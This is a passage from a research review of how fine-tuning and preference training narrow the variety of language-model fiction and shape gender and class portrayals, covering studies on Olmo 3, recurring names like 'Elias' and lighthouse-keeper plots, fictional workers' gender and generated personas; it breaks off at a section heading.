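Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might itself make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics and 32 on geometry, but semantic diversity barely changed on contested topics (0.091 to 0.102) and rose only a little on stories (0.199 to 0.245). They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that users cannot fix it "at inference time alone".

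Their claim that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity is too strong. Suppressing it raised diversity by at least 80% on all three summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. The judge preferred 13% of the Reddit summaries to the human-written reference, down from 38%, so the added variety may be unwanted. Parikh also has some contrary evidence, since 22 of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off gave less conventional answers without it.

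*The Price of Format* seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues more directly, since Yun and colleagues raised diversity by removing the chat template from the same tuned models. Among the intermediate formats they tried, replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones helped only modestly, and even plain labels for "user" and "assistant" kept diversity down. The bare request gave the most varied output. Keeping the template and telling the model to be creative helped much less. On one set of story prompts, that instruction raised semantic diversity from 0.329 to 0.343, while the bare request gave 0.477.

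These experiments changed different things, so their measurements don't conflict. An empty reasoning section leaves the chat template in place, along with whatever habits the template triggers. Removing the template seems to push the model part of the way back towards its base version, including the base version's faults. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and tested it both ways:

| | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
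|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| School mathematics | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% |

Without the template, the model lost everything it had gained on these two tests.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on requests without a template, so it never learned to associate a template with chat. Its semantic diversity on longer stories was 0.526, compared with 0.425 for the model trained and tested with a template. The advantage was much smaller on two short-story tasks (0.398 against 0.365, and 0.391 against 0.377). The example answers evidently reduce a model's diversity somewhat whatever the format, as Karouzos and colleagues would expect.

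The conclusions do conflict. Yun and colleagues showed that users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. But they report no diversity score for a base model, so we can't tell how much of the loss they recovered.

Their result also makes the measurements for each stage harder to interpret. *I've Seen How This Goes* tested the OLMo 2 base model on bare prompts and the tuned models with their chat template, so the template could have caused some of the drop at SFT. The same may be true of Olmo 3. Running the tuned checkpoints on bare prompts would show how much of the drop comes from the template. Comparisons between SFT and DPO are more reliable because both checkpoints can use the same format.

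### Too much variety

A drop in variety from the base model's level is a loss only if that level was right, and models can be either more or less varied than people. Parikh compared the 105 models with word-association data from American undergraduates in about 2004 and found the models' answers more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. Occupations were one exception. "Doctor" was the first answer of 33% of the students and made up 32% of the models' answers. At least on this question, the models did not name a prestigious profession more often than the students did.

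Skobelev and colleagues found the opposite error, too much variety, in some models' programs. They divided the average similarity between two of a model's programs by the average similarity between two human ones, so a ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than people. Before the group fine-tuned them, four instruction-tuned models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too uniform. But one of the Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters, was far too uniform on social surveys, where its answers matched one another 1.6 to 2.0 times as often as people's did.

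The programming result needs the same caution as the Olmo 3 scores. Mistakes may account for some of the extra variety in the models' programs, which only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed their tests.

On one American survey, the smaller Qwen model's match rate was already 0.99 times the human rate before fine-tuning. A small amount of SFT on real answers raised the ratio to 2.22, and more SFT brought it back to about 1. But a model can match the human rate without giving human answers. If 70% of people favour a policy and 30% oppose it, a model with those shares reversed has the same amount of variety.

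### Varied text and varied people

Karouzos and colleagues say their measures capture statistical spread, which they call *distributional* diversity, and can't show which perspectives have disappeared. Sixteen nearly identical answers about immigration would score close to zero even if each one fairly set out four opposing positions. Sixteen stories about an astronaut who finds a door on the Moon could score high for their very different plots, even if every astronaut were a calm engineer with a loving family.

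The scores also compare only outputs from the same prompt, so they would not detect a model that writes varied stories for each prompt but relies on the same few kinds of protagonist across prompts. Kirk and colleagues also measured variety across prompts, which is closer to what critics of sanitised depictions have in mind. None of the four measures tracks whether characters have become richer, happier or more agreeable, so the Olmo 3 results are evidence of narrowing but not evidence for or against idealisation.

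The variety of a model's text and the variety of the people it depicts can move in opposite directions. Olmo 3's text lost most of its variety during SFT. In the earlier OLMo model that Thaler and colleagues studied, SFT brought the gender balance of fictional workers closer to that of the real workforce, although the prompts changed at the same time.

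## Stories about lighthouse keepers: tracing repetition to training data

Word counts can show what a model's stories have in common, whereas a diversity score may show only that they are alike. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were small versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 core words.

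The core words are "lighthouse", three names (Elias, Mara and Elara) and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). Hamilton and Mimno describe the characters' trades as idyllic and pre-modern. A longer list adds blacksmiths, innkeepers and people who look after old things (restorers, collectors and caretakers). More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

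These characters are very different from the professionals in Bian and colleagues' chatrooms. Bakers and fishermen don't have especially prestigious jobs, so if the stories idealise working life, they do it by making work quaint. The surplus of professionals in books might explain a chatroom full of marketing coordinators, but it can't explain a surplus of clockmakers. Word counts also measure narrowing much better than idealisation, because a story counted for mentioning a lighthouse keeper may still portray him as miserable.

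### The search for a source

If models simply imitate their training text, the core words should be common somewhere in it. Hamilton and Mimno looked for them first in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, then in the training data for Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. They trained a classifier to pick out the fiction in that data. The table shows how often the core words occur per million words.

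| Word | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in its post-training data | Olmo 3's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| Clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 27 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

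Amateur writers don't favour these words either. Of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum, only 235 mention a lighthouse, or fewer than one in a thousand. This is strong evidence against simple imitation of web text, because a model that matched the proportions found online would almost never write about a lighthouse keeper, let alone in half of its stories.

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, so post-training is the more likely source. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain a core word. It is fairer to compare Olmo 3's post-training data with Olmo 3's own stories than with the figures for all four models, because the names vary greatly by model. "Elias" is mostly Gemini's, at 10,752 per million words against 9 for Claude, and "Mara" is mostly GPT's. "Elias" is 17 times as common in Olmo 3's stories as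 in its post-training stories, "Elara" 61 times as common and "lighthouse" 194 times as common.

### Why this does not prove that alignment is the cause

Hamilton and Mimno found that the share of stories with a core word rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful alignment algorithms. They also speculate that alignment makes models prefer the "safest" stories in the data. Many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters from games and cartoons, crude humour or adult content, none of which a story about a lighthouse keeper needs.

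The rising shares are weaker evidence than they look:

- SFT has the lowest share but by far the most stories, so it still supplies 2,092 of those with a core word, against 548 for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning.
- Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO data. If 8% of the rejected stories also had a core word, this stage might not favour lighthouses at all.
- The shares for individual datasets imply that about 337 of the 370 reinforcement learning stories came from one collection of instructions with several constraints. That collection trains a skill, and it has no obvious connection with harmlessness.

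The safety explanation does have some support. The highest share of all, 22.8%, was in a safety dataset, though it contained only 101 stories.

Models could also still be imitating the post-training data. Most requests for stories are specific, and a request for a tale about a cartoon character gives little reason to include a lighthouse keeper. Suppose that 1,500 of the 78,958 stories answered a bare request and that 1,200 of these contained a core word. This would be compatible with the total of 3,053, and a model that imitated its examples perfectly would use a core word in 80% of its answers to "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno don't report the share for bare requests, but they did find that core stories were concentrated among generic fiction.

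Preference training could also have amplified a rare pattern. Raising the share of core stories from 3.9% to 88.3% multiplies their odds by about 190. At the optimum of preference training, a story's probability is proportional to $\pi_0e^{\beta r}$, where $\pi_0$ is its probability before preference training, $r$ is its reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. A reward advantage of about 0.52 at $\beta=10$, or about 0.05 at $\beta=100$, would therefore be enough to produce this increase. Such an advantage is plausible, but nobody has measured whether these stories have one.

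Giving the same story opening to Olmo 3's base model and to each later version would help decide between these explanations, as would repeating the post-training without the 3,053 stories. Hamilton and Mimno did neither experiment, so they have found a likely source of the words but have not shown what made them dominant.

*Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs*, an informal test, looked at the probabilities models gave to different character names in a grim fantasy story. Most base models spread probability much more evenly than their fine-tuned versions did, giving no name more than 4%, which suggests that fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer names. The exception was the base version of Qwen 2.5, which gave its most likely name 28%, perhaps because its training text already included chatbot output.

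### Habits passed from model to model

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) had already compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to take on different perspectives. Hamilton attributed this loss of variety to overfitting during alignment, although successive versions can also differ in other ways.

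Hamilton has since described another route in an interview with the journalist Samantha Cole. Developers often train models on text from other companies' models, and many datasets descend from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Cole (2026) reports in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* that 166 of those conversations contain the name "Elias", in the familiar lighthouse style. On this account, models trained on WildChat copied the style and then reproduced it in newer datasets, "like a virus".

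If models inherit the style through example answers, imitation could spread it even if no rater or safety rule favoured it. But 166 conversations in a million are so few that something must have amplified the pattern, and inheritance doesn't explain why the first chatbot used the name so often.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) provide evidence that default names can change within months. They asked nine versions of Claude for short biographies of invented experts, giving each version 30 prompts. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and in 6% of those from Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to use "Aris Thorne", and GPT models tended to use "Elara Voss".

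Human writing on the web can't have changed that much in four months, so the drop must come from how Anthropic selected its data or trained the model. Brzozowski and Chung interpret it as deliberate suppression, but the name returned to 30% in Opus 4.5 that November. Successive models could also differ this much just because they learned from different synthetic examples.

### Stories for 236 countries

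Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied the societies in which such characters live. They asked gpt-4o-mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", replacing "Norwegian" with each of 236 nationalities. They collected 50 stories for each country, or 11,800 in total.

In the typical plot, the main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The community is losing touch with its traditions, or a developer threatens it. The hero organises a festival or similar event, which reconnects people with their heritage and saves the community. Norwegian heroes often meet a forest spirit first. In one story set in Ghana, the young are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero teaches everyone the traditional dances. Titles also repeat, with 23 of the 50 American ones beginning with "The Last Train" and 20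 of the Norwegian stories called "The Whispering Pines".

The stories play down serious conflict but don't always omit it. In one Palestinian story, soldiers advance on a group of laughing boys with batons raised, and the struggle is still going on at the end. More often the characters respond to injustice with murals, vigils and festivals. Israeli stories usually keep war in the background, and the threat may come from a property developer who wants to clear an olive grove. There is almost no romance in any of the stories.

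The evidence for a single worldwide plot is less systematic than the number of stories suggests. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many other countries, but the study doesn't count how many stories follow the plot and has no matching set of human stories. Norwegian folktales are a useful contrast because their best-known hero leaves home for good and wins a princess and half a kingdom, but a modern Norwegian asked for a 1,500-word story might write about something else.

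Rettberg and Wigers consider all three explanations for the sameness:

- *Web corpora.* The American plot closely resembles that of the romantic television films made by the Hallmark channel. In a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of them, 40% had a heroine who returned to her home town. But a model that copied these films should also have copied the romance.
- *Filtering and alignment.* Either could have removed romance and violence. Rettberg and Wigers think that the blandness of the Palestinian and Israeli stories probably comes from both deliberate restrictions and the model's tendency to average its training text. However, they base their description of the model's alignment on documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, a separate series.
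- *Prompt design.* They ask whether their own prompt caused the similarity. They included "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels without it. Later they found that removing the word usually changed the language of the story to that of the country, so one word can matter a great deal.

The nationality in the prompt may matter even more. A writer who knows only that a story must be Norwegian will probably write about fjords and old customs, which lead naturally to a plot about saving traditions. But the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hamilton and Mimno's prompts named no country and a fifth of the resulting stories still contained the word "village".

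### Are human plots more varied?

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, give an example of both narrowing and idealisation. In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the beginning of the story and collected 100 endings, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 endings and the second right in 18, and in others he walked with him to show the way. Sixteen endings used a bakery as a landmark.

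To measure such repetition, they cut a story off at successive points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each. For a later passage $i$, let $p_{i,j}$ be the share of continuations from cut $j$ that contain a similar event. The passage's originality score is

$$S_i=-\frac{\sum_j \lambda^j\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_j\lambda^j}$$

with $\lambda=0.9$, so repetition counts for more when the model had seen less of the story. An event that recurs in one continuation out of 20 scores 3.0. In their printed example, passages that never recur score 13.8, so a story's average depends heavily on how many of its events never recur.

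Human writing scored much higher than GPT-4's and Llama 3's, both for Reddit stories and for summaries of television episodes. The score compares a human story with what a model would have written, so it would be high even if all people told the same story, as long as the model never told it. The higher score alone therefore doesn't show that people's plots are more varied. Llama 3's plots remained predictable when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the two models do share plots.

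In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared human stories with one another. They took 44 prompts from the Reddit writing forum, with pairs of popular human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. A judge then compared two candidate stories with a reference story and chose the one more similar to it in theme, events and outcome.

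People judged 100 of these sets, and automated methods that agreed with them about 80% of the time judged the rest. In the largest comparison, when one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the judge would have picked it half the time if the source made no difference. It picked that candidate more than 80% of the time for most models but only 30.8% of the time for people, so a human story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's.

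This makes sense if models write something close to an average story. If human stories were points spread evenly around a circle, with the model's story at the centre, the model's story would be closer to any given human story than two thirds of the other human stories are. A model can therefore seem close to human writing in every individual comparison and still have very little of its variety.

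Thennal and Hatzel also tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the largest comparison, the SFT version's stories were the least alike of any model's, with a score of 62.6%. Stories became more alike after DPO and stayed so after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that preference training narrows plots further, and it agrees with the fall in semantic diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured for Instruct. Thennal and Hatzel left out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so the experiment can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

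### Rewording, temperature and banned names

The prompt is probably not the main cause of the repetition, because better requests do not fully restore variety. Xu and colleagues tried 20 different wordings of their instruction, and the originality scores hardly changed. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and asked for one as different as possible. A model's stories then resembled one another less, but they still resembled other models' stories far more than they resembled human ones.

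Their measure may understate the improvement because it records only which of two stories is closer. If the models' stories moved much further apart but remained closer to one another than to any human story, most judgements would stay the same.

Raising the temperature had a clearer effect, but only before preference training. Among the Olmo 3 versions, the similarity score for SFT fell from 99.2% at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9% at 1.0, while the later versions barely changed. DPO therefore seems to make a model's plots less sensitive to temperature as well as more alike, which supports the alignment explanation better than Hamilton and Mimno's word counts do. Even at the higher temperature, though, the SFT version's stories were rarely closer to human stories than to the other versions' stories.

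Names are easier to change than plots. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages and measured the chance that two characters drawn at random shared a name, which averaged 7.3%. Telling models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce it. Banning each model's 20 most common names did, but other names then became common, such as "Hemlock" for Google's Gemma. The models also invented more names, and the share of characters in English stories whose names appear in an American register of births fell from 52% to 20%.

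The successful method separated naming from writing. The model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, an adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' prompting method. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names the model had already used too often. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4% while keeping 44% of the English names on the register. Most of the reduction came from the two-step procedure. Because the models' training had not changed, this supports the prompt explanation for names.

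The result doesn't extend to plots. Mozo Quesada and colleagues normally required each story to include five given objects. When they dropped this requirement, the stories became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.271 to 0.312. Asking for less clichéd names then barely changed it (0.309). Some of the sameness in Hamilton and Mimno's stories may therefore come from requests that gave the models no specific material to include.

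## Fictional workers: how training changes their gender and their portrayal

If a user asks for a story about a plumber, the model usually has to choose the plumber's gender, and researchers can compare its choices with labour statistics. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Llama families for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. They repeated the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred gender from the names, and its results matched the researchers' hand labels for 98.8% of 3,000 stories.

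Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for only five. Most models made 65% to 80% or more of their characters women. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in American labour statistics, depending on the model. Women were also overrepresented if the standard is an even split rather than the actual workforce.

The ranking of occupations by gender remained conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most female to most male in each model's stories, then compared this order with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All ten models matched the ratings better than the statistics. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.74 against the ratings and 0.66 against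 the statistics, which would mean agreement on about 87% and 83% of pairs if there were no ties. For GPT-4o the difference was only about one percentage point.

This is good evidence that the stereotyped order persists. It is weaker evidence that models match stereotypes more closely than facts, because the labour statistics are coarser than the ratings. For example, writers and authors have separate ratings but share one category in the statistics, which may lower the match with the labour ranking.

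Other studies give mixed evidence about the surplus. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Spillner found too many women in ChatGPT's stories about typically female fields and some typically male ones. But *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender gap of only about 2% across 25 occupations before mitigation, while ethnicity gaps exceeded 10%. With the study's mitigation method, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. If a coin toss decided each character's gender, only about four occupations would have an exact split. Something in the procedure probably led the model to balance the whole set, which it can't do when each story comes from a separate conversation, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

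### Why GPT-2 XL is a poor baseline

Chen and colleagues suspect that SFT and RLHF caused the surplus of women. To check, they compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such training. Men were the protagonists in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories, but the models also differ in size, pretraining text and ability to follow a request.

Thaler and colleagues found that the base version of the older OLMo 7B wrote about too few women and that post-training reversed the shortage. The base version of the newer Olmo 3 already writes about too many. If base models have changed this much within one family, some of the difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o may also have arisen before post-training. However, the two OLMo studies used different prompts, which may account for some of the change between the base models.

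Naming habits could also contribute to the surplus of women. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, and some models reuse a few names, as one version of Claude did with "Elena Vasquez". If those are mostly women's names, the model could produce a large female majority even if nobody had tried to correct a gender imbalance. Nobody has tested how much of the surplus arises this way.

### Olmo 3 from base model to chatbot

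Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) provide a much better comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They asked for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university education, and sampled at four temperatures. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 narratives and left the model to choose it for the rest.

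For the second half, another model read each narrative and inferred the worker's gender. When Gadhia and colleagues tested this method on the narratives with a stated gender, it was correct for 90.5% of them.

The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. If a base model makes a share $p$ of the workers in some job women, multiplying the odds by $k$ gives a new share of

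$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

The table applies the three multipliers to four hypothetical jobs.

| Women in the base model's stories | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The order of the jobs never changes, so a model can write about many more women and still keep a stereotyped ranking. The second and third rows also show why "overcorrection" is ambiguous. If the base model's shares matched the workforce, training would move both jobs away from the labour statistics, but it would move the second closer to an even split and the third further from one.

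Olmo 3's base model already made a larger share of workers women than official American figures do in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, and each stage of post-training widened the gap. The exceptions were the most male-dominated jobs. Across all four versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter. But the statistical model assumes that training changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it can't show whether training weakened some stereotypes more than others.

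Most of the increase occurred between the base model and the SFT version, when the prompt also changed. The three later versions all received the same instructions, and the odds rose only another 36% from SFT to RLVR. The confidence intervals for the stages are wide and overlap heavily, so the evidence that DPO and RLVR added anything is weak.

Higher sampling temperatures lowered the odds that a fictional worker was a woman, possibly because the default character for many of these jobs is a woman and extra randomness produces more men. A university education doubled the odds that the worker was a woman.

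### What the fine-tuning data can explain

Gadhia and colleagues searched the SFT data for a cause. They counted about 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "aunt", and 2.24 million male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. If the model simply copied this overall balance, the surplus would be far too small to explain odds that more than doubled. For most of the 15 occupations, the classifier also labelled more mentions as male than as female.

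Neither count rules out the data as the cause. The occupational count was based on users' requests, but SFT trains a model to imitate the answers. Requests about engineers may refer to men even if most characters invented in answers to open-ended requests are women. The word count covers the whole dataset, including text unrelated to invented people. As with the lighthouse keepers, the relevant examples are answers to requests like the test prompts, and these may be a small and unusual part of the data.

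Gadhia and colleagues describe the SFT version as trained directly from the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that it started from the Think version. The search may therefore also have missed the dataset used to train Think, and any female default in those examples would not appear in the counts. Gadhia and colleagues also did not examine the data for DPO or RLVR.

### Less flattering portraits

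If alignment training idealises people, narratives about workers should become more positive after post-training. In this experiment they became less positive.

Gadhia and colleagues measured tone by sentiment and regard. *Sentiment* is the share of sentences a classifier labels positive minus the share it labels negative. *Regard* is how favourably a text portrays a person. The two can differ, since a cheerful text can still put someone in a demeaning role. The table gives the change from the base model, in standard deviations, after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

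| Characters | Sentiment | Regard | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, gender stated | −1.35, −1.47, −1.63 | −1.15, −1.78, −1.57 | +0.99, +0.69, +0.84 |
| Women, gender stated | −0.89, −1.11, −1.23 | −1.10, −1.49, −1.40 | +0.27, +0.03, +0.13 |
| Men, gender chosen by the model | −0.69, −0.79, −0.51 | −1.02, −1.68, −1.30 | +0.54, +0.32, +0.30 |
| Women, gender chosen by the model | −0.98, −0.99, −0.92 | −0.99, −1.47, −1.18 | +0.91, +0.37, +0.35 |

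Sentiment and regard were lower than in the base model at every stage, for both genders and in both settings. Semantic diversity rose, except that for women whose gender was stated, the increases after DPO and RLVR were too small to distinguish from zero. The wording of the narratives also became more varied. On their face, these results contradict the claim that alignment sanitises characters.

The exception for women is larger than it first appears. In the base model, narratives about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than those about men. After each stage of post-training, narratives about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than men's, based on combining the published estimates. Sentiment also fell less for women, so the tuned models' narratives about women were more uniform and more positive than those about men.

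When the model chose the gender itself, the diversity gap did not appear, and sentiment fell more for women than for men after SFT and RLVR. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt states the gender. Wang and colleagues also found that explicit identity labels affect how a model writes.

Class mattered more than gender in some respects. A university education raised sentiment by 0.48 standard deviations and regard by 0.54, compared with a gender gap in regard of 0.20 in the base model. With gender stated, teachers scored 1.20 standard deviations above artists on regard, and mechanics scored 0.95 below. A model could give mechanics their proper share of stories and still portray them less favourably than professors. The education and occupation figures combine all four versions of the model, so they can't show whether post-training created these differences or the base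 model already had them.

### Could the prompt explain the change in tone?

Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a description of the planned narrative, followed by an opening such as "The carpenter is". They instructed the later versions to write the narrative. Both prompts mentioned the worker's background, aspirations, daily life and challenges, but a model trained to follow instructions is more likely to cover all four.

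This could account for much of the fall in sentiment. Suppose a base model writes ten positive sentences about a carpenter and never reaches the challenges the prompt asks for. Its score is 1. A tuned model that writes eight positive sentences and two about debts and a bad back scores 0.6. The tuned model's narrative is less sanitised, but that may show only that the model did what the researchers asked. If the prompt had left out challenges, its narrative might have been as positive as the base model's.

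The prompt's wording may also matter, since "The carpenter is" invites a more general description than an instruction to write about a person, which calls for an individual with a name and a past. The base model's narratives also repeated words more, which can be a sign that the text is stuck in a loop. Post-training could therefore have increased variety partly by reducing this repetition, which has little to do with how models depict people.

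Comparisons among the three later versions avoid this problem because their prompts were identical. Subtracting the estimates in the table shows that regard fell by a further 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations between SFT and DPO in all four groups, while sentiment fell only slightly. RLVR then reversed part of the fall in regard. Gadhia and colleagues did not test these differences directly, but the fall in regard across all four groups under DPO is the study's best evidence that preference training need not make portrayals more flattering.

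That finding doesn't settle how training on human ratings would affect a model. Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs contrast a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, so the fall in regard is weak evidence of which portrayals people prefer. The study also has no human-written narratives for comparison, so it's unclear whether the regard score, even after a large fall, is still higher than a realistic portrait of a carpenter's life would get.

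### Why two studies of Olmo 3 disagree about variety

Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories, while Gadhia and colleagues found that it usually added some. Both used the 7-billion-parameter model and measured the average distance between embeddings.

| | Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct route | Gadhia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stories from 500 writing prompts | Narratives of up to 300 words about a specified worker |
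| Outputs per prompt | 16 | 10 with gender stated, 20 otherwise |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Base model to SFT | Down from 0.540 to 0.276 | Up by 0.3 to 1.0 standard deviations |
| SFT to DPO | Down from 0.276 to 0.225 | Down by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations |
| DPO to RLVR | Down from 0.225 to 0.202 | Between −0.02 and +0.15 standard deviations |

DPO reduced variety in both studies. Their results differ sharply only for the step from the base model to SFT, where Gadhia and colleagues changed the form of the prompt, so that change is the most likely source of the conflict.

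The tasks would constrain the base model to different degrees. Given a writing prompt, it can take a story almost anywhere, or ramble, and its 16 outputs were very different from one another. A long description of a carpenter's narrative, followed by "The carpenter is", constrains it much more. Its outputs then vary little, so a tuned model that invents a new family and home town each time can easily produce more variety, even if every carpenter has much the same life.

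Temperature is a less likely explanation. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the diversity of its stories rose only from 0.540 to 0.588. Gadhia and colleagues included a much lower temperature, which could have made the base model unusually repetitive. But they adjusted for this and found temperature had less effect than post-training. The studies also used different embedding models, which could change the size of the results.

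The large loss that Karouzos and colleagues found is better evidence about open-ended fiction, and the gain about requests that specify a worker and what to cover. Neither result shows how post-training affects variety in general. Researchers could find out how much of the gain came from training by having all four versions continue "The carpenter is".

### How models judge a user's competence

A model may also make assumptions about the people it talks to. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured these assumptions inside three small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3. They recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers, while the models read sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices. Subtracting the novice average from the expert average gave a direction $e$ that represents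 expertise. For a user who mentions being, say, a woman and a developer, the expertise score is

$$E=h\cdot\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message. A higher score means that the activity lies further in the expert direction.

To check that this direction affects behaviour, Fuentes and Mueller added it to the activity of Gemma 2 2B while the model assessed job applicants. This raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 24.8%.

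They then compared base and instruction-tuned versions on professional questions from users who mentioned their gender, race, income or other traits. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the groups much the same. Similarly, for fictional workers, post-training raised the share of women but left the ranking of jobs largely intact. The evidence about bias is mixed, however, because neither hiring rates nor expertise scores in the hiring test differed significantly by race or gender.

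Instruction tuning did introduce one consistent difference that the base models lacked. Tuned models wrote at a lower reading level for users who said they had a low income than for those who said they had a high income. Income is a poor guide to whether a developer can understand an answer about code. The gaps by age and education also grew, so the models may have learned to adapt their answers to the reader and then extended this to income.

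## Generated personas and the effect of prompt wording

A simulated election or product test may need thousands of characters, while a short story needs only a handful. Researchers and companies increasingly ask models to invent these characters as *personas*, descriptions of people that a model can then act out. Wang and colleagues point out that some firms already sell synthetic users in place of human participants.

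The main design choice in generating personas is how much of each person to specify in advance. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common methods into four types, each of which leaves more to the model than the one before.

| Type of persona | Fixed from census data | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Census only | Age, sex, race and state | Nothing |
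| Objective table | The same | Education, income, occupation and similar facts, mostly from fixed lists |
| Subjective table | The same | Also personality, lifestyle, religion and politics |
| Free description | The same | Everything else, in prose |

A model can't skew an attribute that researchers have already drawn from official statistics. But the statistics often give only separate totals, such as how many people are in each age group and how many are in each income band. Combining attributes at random produces unlikely people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how Nvidia avoids this in its Nemotron-Personas datasets by drawing selected attributes jointly before a model writes the description.

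*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) starts with life stories rather than demographic traits. A model writes the stories with few restrictions. Researchers then ask each invented person about traits such as age and income, and pick a set that matches the target population. This corrects the proportions, but it can't add kinds of people the model never writes about.

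### When the model supplies more of the detail

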